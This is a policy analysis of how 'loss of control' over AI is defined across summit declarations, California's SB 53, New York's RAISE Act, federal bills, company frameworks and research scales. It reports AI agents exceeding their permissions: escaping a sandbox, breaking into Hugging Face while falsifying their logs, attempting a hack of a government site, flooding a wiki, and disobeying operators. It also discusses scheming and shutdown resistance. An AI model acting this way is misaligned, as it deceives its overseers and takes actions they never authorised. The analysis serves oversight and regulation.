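The Shanghai statement is good evidence that the difference between "loss of control" and *shikong* does not by itself prevent agreement. It is much weaker evidence that governments could agree. The organisers had brought together people who already worried about AI escaping control, and none of the signatories had to protect a national industry or defend the text in a parliament. A diplomat might privately accept the statement's definition but refuse to sign because of what other countries could demand next.

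### Other reasons to sign

The summit texts were not binding, which may explain why governments signed them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA similarly complained that the November 2026 Paris Declaration lacked force. But if signing had no consequences, the United States would have had little reason to refuse in February 2025. Governments evidently think that even a non-binding text has consequences, perhaps because campaigners will quote it back at them and the next negotiators will start from it.

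Some leaders also seem to have been frightened. A few days before the September appeal, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded to warnings from inside the AI industry. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. The appeal refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its signatories had an actual event in mind, so they did not need an ambiguous phrase to share a worry.

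Fear explains why governments wanted to write about control, but not why they used such general words. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University offers a likely reason in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She thinks the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. A government in this position would find it much easier to name the danger than to accept limits on its own companies.

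China may also have signed at Bletchley, whatever it thought of "issues of control", because it wanted to be included in later summits. It had just complained about exclusive AI groups, and refusing to sign would have given the organisers of this first summit an excuse not to invite it again.

The same wish can also keep a government from signing. Stanciuc reports that in the week of the September appeal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement of his own. France was seven weeks from hosting one. Both governments may have preferred to lead their own initiative rather than become the twenty-first signatory to someone else's.

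All of these motives could have played a part, and vague wording probably helped negotiators avoid an argument. But governments seem to have been more wary of specific duties than of a specific meaning. The United States accepted the detailed description of runaway models in Seoul, where it had few consequences, but did not join the September appeal, which left control undefined but demanded mandatory tests. The change of president between the two complicates this comparison. Still, the November 2026 Paris Declaration also suggests that duties were the greater concern. In the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and France, Japan and the UK all signed.

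### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind a "core principle" that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

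Burnham's main worry is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. This could combine passive and active loss of control. A company could deliberately hand its research over to AI (passive) and then find that the resulting system resists correction (active).

The British government proposes four "guardrails". AI should do what "we" want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. Finally, the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and is kept away from "bad actors".

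The guardrail about AI doing what "we" want comes close to defining control in the system sense, but "we" could mean the public, the government or the company. For example, a surveillance system that tracks dissidents does what one government wants. Keeping AI from bad actors is about custody and proliferation, so the British have again put several dangers under one heading.

People can support incident reporting and independent checks for different reasons. A government worried about disobedient models and another worried about stolen ones could both want to hear quickly when something goes wrong at a laboratory. These parts of the plan come closest to the kind of agreement Stix and Maas recommended, provided the governments settle what developers must report and what the experts may inspect.

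Burnham is therefore trying to get agreement on a principle before its details, as constitution-writers often do. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech is crucial to making a constitution, while agreement on particular practices is crucial to living under it. But a new constitution usually comes with courts that can fill in the details, and the G20 has no court.

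Burnham needs more help with the standards than with the principle, since Xi and Bessent have both endorsed something like the principle. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish the standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, which will give the same governments a more specific text to accept or reject. If one of them supports the principle but refuses the standards, its negotiators should have to say whether they object to the definition of control or to the inspections.

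## Which incidents count under which law?

Unlike a declaration about control, a reporting law requires someone to decide whether a particular event was a loss of control, because a company may have to report it to the state. Since 2025, American legislators have put the phrase into at least two state laws and two federal bills, and an event can count under one of these texts but not another. The texts differ more over whether someone must be hurt for an event to count than over what control means.

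### An injury test in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists four kinds of incident:

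- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's deception of its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour

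A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. One way a model can cause such an incident is by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The legislature did not define "loss of control", but the rest of the statute narrows its meaning. Stolen weights have their own entry, so the term presumably means something other than theft. The wording about a model evading control also points to the system sense. A model that copies its own weights to an outside server could fall under both entries, because the entry on weights does not specify who does the copying.

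Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons comes under catastrophic risk, not loss of control. The statute also excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, which would rule out much of the basic weapons theory that worried the Chinese standards committee TC260.

In practice, the injury test matters more than the meaning of "loss of control". Suppose a trading agent ignores its operators for two days and loses $900 million of their clients' money before they stop it. Whether or not the operators "lost control", the developer has to report the incident only if the agent also deceived the developer, because nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion.

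Legislators amended the bill to limit some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This limit has advantages, because whether somebody was injured is a question of fact and officials do not have to read about every case of chatbot misbehavior. But the legislature also declared that prompt reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", and waiting until somebody is injured delays those reports.

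The law's first real test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

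KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law didn't cover the hack partly because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion applies only to the law's entry on deception. The entries on loss of control and stolen weights have no exception for tests, and the hack fell outside them because nobody had died or been injured.

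Whether the deception entry applies is less clear than Snow's remark suggests. According to Mission Local, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, so the exclusion for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" arguably did not apply. Officials could still have concluded that the episode did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk, though that conclusion is hard to reach about agents that had just broken into another company.

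New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments the following March. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments aligned it with California's law. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law in almost the same words. Although the amendments were meant to make the law more specific, they adopted the phrase "loss of control", which California had left undefined.

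New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. In California, the reporting period starts when the company "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to spend weeks deciding whether an event qualifies. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

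### A bill that counts almost any disobedience

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill on the day California's became law, and they did define the phrase. In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
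- deviates from rules set by its designers or operators
- changes its rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- "operates beyond the scope intended"
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

Only the last item mentions harm. Each of the other six makes sense alone, so although a lawyer might argue that "otherwise" implies harm in them too, that reading is strained. A system that acts outside its intended scope therefore meets the definition of a loss-of-control scenario even if it harms no one. An example is a bank's chatbot that is meant only for questions about accounts but helps a customer with a soup recipe.

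The bill lists loss of control as one of several "adverse AI incidents". It lists scheming, which means deceiving designers or operators, separately, although a system that deceives its operators to avoid shutdown would meet both definitions. The bill also lists a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which covers part of the societal sense of loss of control. It does not list theft of weights, but a theft might still count as a "risk of weaponization" if the thieves worked for a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the government.

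The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely each advanced system is to cause an incident. It would not require companies to report incidents. Developers that refused to take part in the programme could not deploy their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of loss of control is broad. If any departure from instructions counts, the likelihood of a loss-of-control scenario is close to 100% for every system, and Congress could not use the figure to distinguish dangerous models from merely error-prone ones. Testers could avoid this problem by recording each of the seven behaviours separately.

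The bill has not become law. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) still described the auditing that the bill "would" require.

### The main federal bill of 2026 leaves the phrase undefined

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, probably the year's main federal bill on advanced models. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting to avoid rules that differ from state to state.

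The list of critical safety incidents in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows California's, with one large change. Unauthorised access to weights and "loss of control of such model" both count whether or not anybody is hurt. The definitions section explains "model weight", "property" and "affiliate", but not loss of control.

Leaving "loss of control" undefined matters little in California, because the injury test settles most cases regardless of what the phrase means. Without that test, a company whose agent ignored an instruction for ten minutes would have to judge whether it had lost control of the model to decide whether to report the incident, and the bill's definitions would not help. A cautious company might report every such episode, while one worried about bad publicity might report none.

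It is doubtful that Congress will pass the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed both chambers will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Four events

Two recent events at OpenAI show how much these texts differ. On 25 September 2026 the company disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, which it discovered only during a later review of its models' behaviour. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, as well as Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no use of the commission's credentials or changes to its systems, and no access to non-public information.

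The research laboratory Transluce reported a more serious incident, in which agents apparently from OpenAI attempted a crude hack of a Department of Education website and failed. The department found no effect on its website or databases. Moon (2026) covered the disclosures under the headline *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, which suggests a break-in, while OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed involved routine research on public web pages.

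OpenAI reported the other event in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. A research model had gained limited internet access, and the company responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

The other two events are invented. In one, a gang steals the weights of a frontier model and sells copies, but nobody has been hurt yet. In the other, a housing agency uses a frontier model to allocate homes. The model applies the agency's rules exactly, but staff cannot override its decisions.

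| Event | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents on government websites** | No, without injury or catastrophic damage | Probably, as acting beyond the intended scope | Depends on the undefined phrase |
| **OpenAI research model with internet access** | No, on the published facts | Yes, if nobody intended it to have that access | Depends on the undefined phrase |
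| **Theft of weights** | Only once it leads to death or injury | Not as loss of control, though perhaps as a weaponisation risk | Yes, as a weights incident |
| **Agency that cannot override decisions** | No, unless somebody is hurt, and then it depends on the undefined phrase | Not as loss of control, though perhaps as an erosion of civil liberties | Depends on the undefined phrase |

The RAISE Act was not yet in force when the two OpenAI events happened, so the answers for New York show what it would require if similar events happened in January or later.

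The government websites case probably meets the Hawley–Blumenthal definition because OpenAI itself called the subject of its review "misaligned model activity", which suggests that the agents had done things OpenAI did not intend. Transluce's statement that some agents had violated the websites' usage policies is weaker support, because the definition concerns rules set by the AI system's own designers or operators, and a website's owner is neither. Agents that only read public pages, as their task required, would not meet the definition. The attempted hack almost certainly would, unless somebody had told the agents to try it.

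The hypothetical theft shows the main weakness of the injury test. When a developer's own system goes wrong, the developer has logs and a good chance of learning about any injury, but a stolen copy runs on somebody else's computers. If a buyer uses it a year later to sabotage a hospital, the developer may never find out that its model was involved, or that it had to file a report. California's test therefore requires harm before a report is due, even though this is the case where the company is least likely to learn of the harm. Reporting the theft itself, as under the FRONTIER Act, makes much more sense.

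In the housing agency example, the system obeys its instructions, but people still cannot correct it. Suppose a homeless family dies in the cold after a refusal that every official could see was wrong. The death would meet California's injury test, so whether the incident counts would depend on whether "loss of control" includes a model that works as designed. The contrast with theft suggests only that the phrase doesn't mean losing custody of the weights. Even if the death counted, the duty to report it would fall on the model's developer, who might know nothing about the agency's software.

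### Counts, duties and alarms

From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must publish yearly figures on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If officials judge other cases as they judged the Hugging Face hack, the first report may contain no loss-of-control incidents, even though OpenAI's agents broke into another company that year. A reader could easily conclude that nothing had happened. A single large company could probably record thousands of loss-of-control scenarios in a week under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires a system outside anyone's control, would probably exclude all four events in the table.

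Even if two offices apply the same words, their totals could be misleading. Both states will publish anonymised figures, with New York's beginning in 2028. If a company reports one accident to both states, anyone who adds the totals will count it twice without being able to tell.

Companies also keep their own counts. By late September, OpenAI had published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, along with a framework for disclosing what it calls misalignment. Blumenthal's letter asked for a list of every incident in which agents "escaped containment and engaged in unauthorized activities". That request is much narrower than his bill, because an agent with permission to use the internet has not escaped containment. The incidents involving agents on the government websites may belong in OpenAI's list and the bill's statistics but not in the reply to Blumenthal's letter.

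If a company learns on 4 January 2027 that a runaway model has injured somebody, it must report it to New York by 7 January and to California by 19 January. If the model has only ignored its operators, the company does not have to file a loss-of-control report in either state. A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice would have to assess the risk that people lose the ability to direct a model, whether or not anybody has been hurt.

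Outsiders, and companies acting voluntarily, have reported many of the incidents so far. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Mission Local points out that SB 53 did not cover this case. The Paris Declaration's signatories saw value in telling one another about "AI control incidents", but they have not yet agreed on what those are.

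In August, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the state to strengthen SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Removing the injury test for every category would go too far while loss of control remains undefined. The state could start with stolen weights, because people can usually agree on whether somebody has taken a file.

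### How companies turn the phrase into a number

Engineers deciding whether to release a model need something to measure, even if legislators leave "loss of control" undefined. In a framework from August 2025, the AI company xAI chose to measure honesty because it regarded deception as a tendency that makes loss of control more likely. It would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK.

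In the test, researchers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes. They then pressure it to say something different, for example by having it defend a company's reputation. They count the second answer as a lie if it contradicts the first. A model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would have met xAI's condition.

Honesty matters to control in the system sense because people who supervise an agent rely partly on its own account of what it has done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had falsified their logs. But the honesty score is a poor measure of whether anybody has lost control. The retailer's disobedient purchasing agent could have disclosed its second account and scored perfectly. A model that lies because its operator's instructions push it to can score badly even though it is doing as it was told.

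The score does not measure loss of control in the other three senses. A stolen model is as honest as the original, at least until the thief retrains it. An honest model can spread weapons knowledge, and the housing agency's system could explain each of its decisions truthfully even if nobody could change them.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, from 2026, treats loss of control as a whole risk domain. This is better than starting from a single trait, because a domain can cover several kinds of evidence, such as whether a model resists shutdown or evades monitoring. Since the framework puts weapons knowledge in a separate domain, "loss of control" most naturally has the system sense here too. Judgements about a whole domain are harder to compare between companies than percentages are, but comparing percentages is only useful if they measure the right thing.

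OpenAI has tried to measure a capability instead of a tendency. In February 2026 it told Fortune (2026) that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated "long-range autonomy", based on proxy tests and its experts' judgement, but admitted that it had no definitive way to assess this. Long-range autonomy is necessary for some losses of control but is not enough to cause one, since a system can work alone for weeks and do exactly what its owner wants.

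The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes capability, tendency and opportunity conditions for a loss of control. An autonomy test addresses capability and an honesty test addresses tendency, but neither addresses opportunity. In September, OpenAI stopped training because a research model had internet access, which is a matter of opportunity that neither test would have revealed.

These choices have legal consequences in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under it. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for "loss of control". The accusation concerns missing documents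 rather than an accident.

A company that has written "loss of control" into its own framework can face legal trouble over it before anyone is injured. Large developers can't leave the subject out, because the law requires their frameworks to cover models that get around oversight during internal use. But each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, and it is less likely to violate its framework if it words its commitments vaguely.

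## Would a single definition help?

In 2025, Stix and colleagues looked for a definition of "loss of control" that everyone could adopt and did not find one. Besides their differences over recovery, the published definitions differ on how capable the AI must be. Some researchers seem to reserve the term for systems more intelligent than humans, while Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". So Stix and colleagues examined descriptions of disasters instead, to find out what writers on the subject have in mind.

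### Apollo Research's three degrees

They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three filters. First, a passage had to explain how its outcome would come about, in a detailed story or argument. Second, it had to fit at least one of four definitions, from the EU's Code of Practice, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus. Forty scenarios passed both filters. Third, the outcome had to be concrete enough for somebody to estimate its cost, which left 12 scenarios. The researchers used published estimates of similar disasters for half of these and made their own rough calculations for the rest.

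Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. The others are two engineered pandemics, two breakdowns of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

Stix and colleagues compared the scenarios on two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set in motion. They then proposed three degrees:

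- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. In one real case, a user told OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and the agent bought it without asking.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take it offline.
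- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. They started from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. They do not think deviations should count as loss of control. They also argue that legal obligations should differ across the three degrees, because treating them alike risks overreacting to minor failures and preparing too little for serious ones.

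### What the scale can and cannot sort

The $1.4 billion line is open to question, because the same US assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system did $500 million of damage to a city's water network, the event would be well above the $100 million threshold but would still be a deviation on Apollo's scale.

The scenarios do not support this line either. The least costly would cost about $30 billion, more than twenty times as much, so the researchers could have drawn the line almost anywhere below that and the same scenarios would have fallen above it. They infer from the gap that "loss of control" does not refer to smaller events, but the works they chose are weak evidence of what the phrase means. Those works are about the future of AI and its dangers, so they naturally describe large disasters, and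 most of them do not use the phrase.

Stix and colleagues also used a single economic estimate for both severity and persistence, because harm that lasts longer usually costs more. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, though they acknowledge that the two are not always equivalent. Suppose trading agents destroy $20 billion in ten minutes and their operator then switches them off. The harm is severe but not persistent. Or suppose a model copies itself across the internet and nobody can remove it, but it only steals a few dollars' worth of computing time a day. Judged by cost, this is a deviation, which is supposed to be easy to contain. Yet nobody can regain control of the model, so it meets the far more demanding definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

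Within a year of the scale's publication, other researchers had read it in different ways, even though its inventors had defined the terms with some care. Uuk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe bounded loss of control as having low persistence, although Stix and colleagues call it difficult to contain. Bollinger and colleagues present the three degrees only as bands of severity.

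Extinction is prominent partly because of the study's method. It is unusually easy to price, at about $550 trillion in this study, so scenarios that end in it were more likely to pass the last filter. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this. The results therefore don't show that a third of the serious literature on loss of control is about extinction.

Other permanent outcomes are harder to classify. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that people might never regain control but still survive, for example in a lasting dystopia. Stix and colleagues sometimes define strict loss of control as extinction and sometimes give extinction only as an example, so it is unclear whether such a dystopia would count. They left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, which also leaves out most of the societal sense of loss of control.

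Grading by degree reduces vagueness but does not resolve ambiguity. It replaces the question of whether an event was serious enough with an estimate of its cost in money, which an official cannot make two hours into an emergency. The ambiguity remains because a $5 billion fraud costs the same whether a disobedient agent commits it or a thief commits it with a stolen model that follows every order. Stix and colleagues had mostly settled on the system sense when they chose the four definitions for their filter, before they assigned any dollar amounts.

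### Grading by evidence or by cause

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes a scale based on what people have observed rather than on cost. Its warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 1, worrying behaviour such as deception or resistance to shutdown has appeared only in research. At level 3, it appears repeatedly in products in use. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work, and there is large-scale harm.

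Before a disaster, this is more useful than a scale of damage, because officials can raise the warning level while the damage is still small. But the levels depend on how AI systems behave, so they would not rise in response to an ordinary theft of model weights or a ministry's growing dependence on a system that works.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* instead sorts recoverable emergencies by cause. In *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, so responders need measures they can escalate. In *accidental* loss of control, the problem comes from how systems and institutions interact, and the paper recommends circuit breakers, like the automatic halts on stock exchanges. Responders can use this division to decide what to do, which they cannot do with a sum of money. It works less well for gradual disempowerment, which the paper lists as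 accidental, because a society that has become dependent on AI cannot manage without it while a circuit breaker is in effect.

### Asking how control failed

Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety engineering instead of proposing a new definition. The method is associated with the researcher Nancy Leveson, and industries have used it for decades to identify how accidents could happen.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Then they draw the control structure, including the *actuator*, which carries out the controller's orders, and the *process model*, which is the controller's beliefs about how the process works. Next, they consider whether each order could be missing when needed, given when not needed, given at the wrong time, or left in force for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for what could cause these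 problems.

The retailer's purchasing agent shows what this adds. Suppose the manager's daily report covered only the agent's first account and not its second. The agent disobeyed, but the report, which was the manager's sensor, also failed, so the manager still believed that the orders had stopped. An automatic alert for new accounts would have caught the problem, even if nobody ever learned why the agent disobeyed.

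Barrett and colleagues also describe failures in which humans are at fault. Managers may know that they should switch a system off but refuse because the business depends on it. A company may drop its safety rules because nothing has gone wrong yet, when it has only been lucky. Leveson found that controls often decay like this for a long time before an accident, which is why Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits.

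The method's main advantage is that analysts must first decide who is supposed to control what, which the phrase "loss of control" doesn't specify. In *Engineering a Safer World*, a researcher who modelled these risks for the UK government in 2024 calls the concept "quite slippery" and recommends this kind of systems thinking to understand it.

But the method is a limited replacement for a definition. It helps engineers find weaknesses in one system and doesn't help legislators decide which failures a company must report. Barrett and colleagues excluded malicious people, and therefore most thefts, from their study, though they think the method could also be used for security. They leave open whether it would work for AI far more capable than today's. Chin and colleagues' goal-based definition is a better starting point for a whole society.

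### Different kinds, different names

Bollinger and colleagues, who are trying to detect loss of control, object that the single term covers events that investigators would have to look for in different places.

They describe two such events. A *power-seeking agent* escapes from its developer and gathers money and computing power, so investigators would look for odd network traffic and unexplained cloud bills. In an *institutional compromise*, an AI system with legitimate access to, say, military supplies starts making decisions that its commanders never intended. Its network traffic would look normal because the system is authorized to use the network. Investigators would learn more from purchasing records and from whether staff still check what the system does. Either event could be large or small, so investigators could not tell from its degree where to look.

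The lack of agreed names also makes it hard to count incidents. Bollinger and colleagues write that nobody has confirmed a real-world loss of control, but also that a chatbot getting round a safety rule technically counts as one. They cite the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The observatory searched more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with chatbots and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming. Apollo's threshold would probably exclude all of them. The figure is still informative because "scheming" is a much narrower label than "loss of control".

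Other researchers have begun to use narrower names too. Uuk and colleagues call their subject "loss of control from power-seeking AI", which excludes theft and gradual dependence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish loss of control *of* AI, where a system gets round its safeguards, from loss of control *to* AI, where people give up their power or find that they cannot resist. They compare this to the Soviet Union, whose citizens handed control to a political system that eventually nobody controlled. The distinction is sensible, but a hurried reader or a translator could easily miss it because it depends on one preposition. An AI takeover would also fit both descriptions.

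Plainer names already exist for most of the four senses. A text can refer to a system that defies its operators, to stolen or leaked weights, to the spread of dangerous capabilities, or to human disempowerment. Some events, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, need two of these names, but that isn't a serious problem. The law likewise keeps separate names for burglary and assault, even though one person can commit both in the same incident.

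Using a separate name for each meaning of "loss of control" resolves the ambiguity, but each name still has borderline cases. "Stolen weights" is fairly clear, but "disempowerment" is about as vague as "loss of control".

| Proposal | System sense | Custody sense | Proliferation sense | Societal sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo's three degrees** | Yes, above about $1.4 billion | Not distinguished | Includes pandemics, but sorts them by damage | Left out |
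| **Warning levels** | Yes, by strength of evidence | Only if the model helps | No | Not in the levels |
| **Adversarial or accidental** | Yes | Only if the model helps | No | Listed as accidental |
| **Barrett and colleagues' method** | Yes | Possible, but not studied | Not studied | Only within one institution |
| **Separate names** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but vaguely |

### The case for leaving the phrase open

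One good reason not to fix a definition yet is that an open phrase lets people with different worries work together. A researcher who fears rogue agents and an official who fears dependence on AI can support the same institute or attend the same summit, whereas a strict definition would leave out one of their concerns.

An open phrase can also cover events nobody foresaw. If governments had limited the term to machines smarter than humans, it would exclude the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

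The most serious worry is that an early definition could exclude the worst cases. People tend to define what they can describe and measure, and they may not be able to do either for the gravest dangers. Stix and colleagues had to drop 28 of their 40 scenarios because they could not estimate the economic cost, and nothing suggests that those scenarios were less dangerous. Similarly, Uuk and colleagues warn that the evidence for loss of control may look weaker than the evidence for simpler risks, even when loss of control is just as dangerous. They advise regulators not to demand the same standard of proof for both.

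These are strong arguments for open wording in a declaration, which is meant to direct attention and does little harm if it directs it too widely. The argument about coalitions is the weakest of the three, since Chinese and Western scientists did sign a fairly precise definition in Shanghai, and governments have seemed more wary of accepting duties than of agreeing on definitions. Parties that can't agree on a definition can still publish their own side by side, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did.

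A duty is different, because somebody has to obey it. A company that faces a fine for failing to report a "loss of control" needs to know which events count, and so does the official who checks. Open wording does not protect the public from unforeseen events if each company can decide that its own event was something else. The undefined phrase in the FRONTIER Act has this problem.

A law can be precise without relying on a single definition. It could list events that engineers can recognise, such as a system continuing to run after an order to stop, a model copying its weights without permission, or somebody stealing the weights. Lists go out of date, and Barrett and colleagues warn that safety rules do too when technology changes. Legislators could therefore let a regulator add to the list. They could also require a short notice, with lighter penalties, for any other event in which a developer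 could not stop or correct its model.

Degrees would still be useful in such a law, but only after the kind of event is clear, because a company usually knows what has happened before it knows how much damage will result. If a company discovers that its model weights have been stolen, it can report the theft that day and send an estimate of the damage later.
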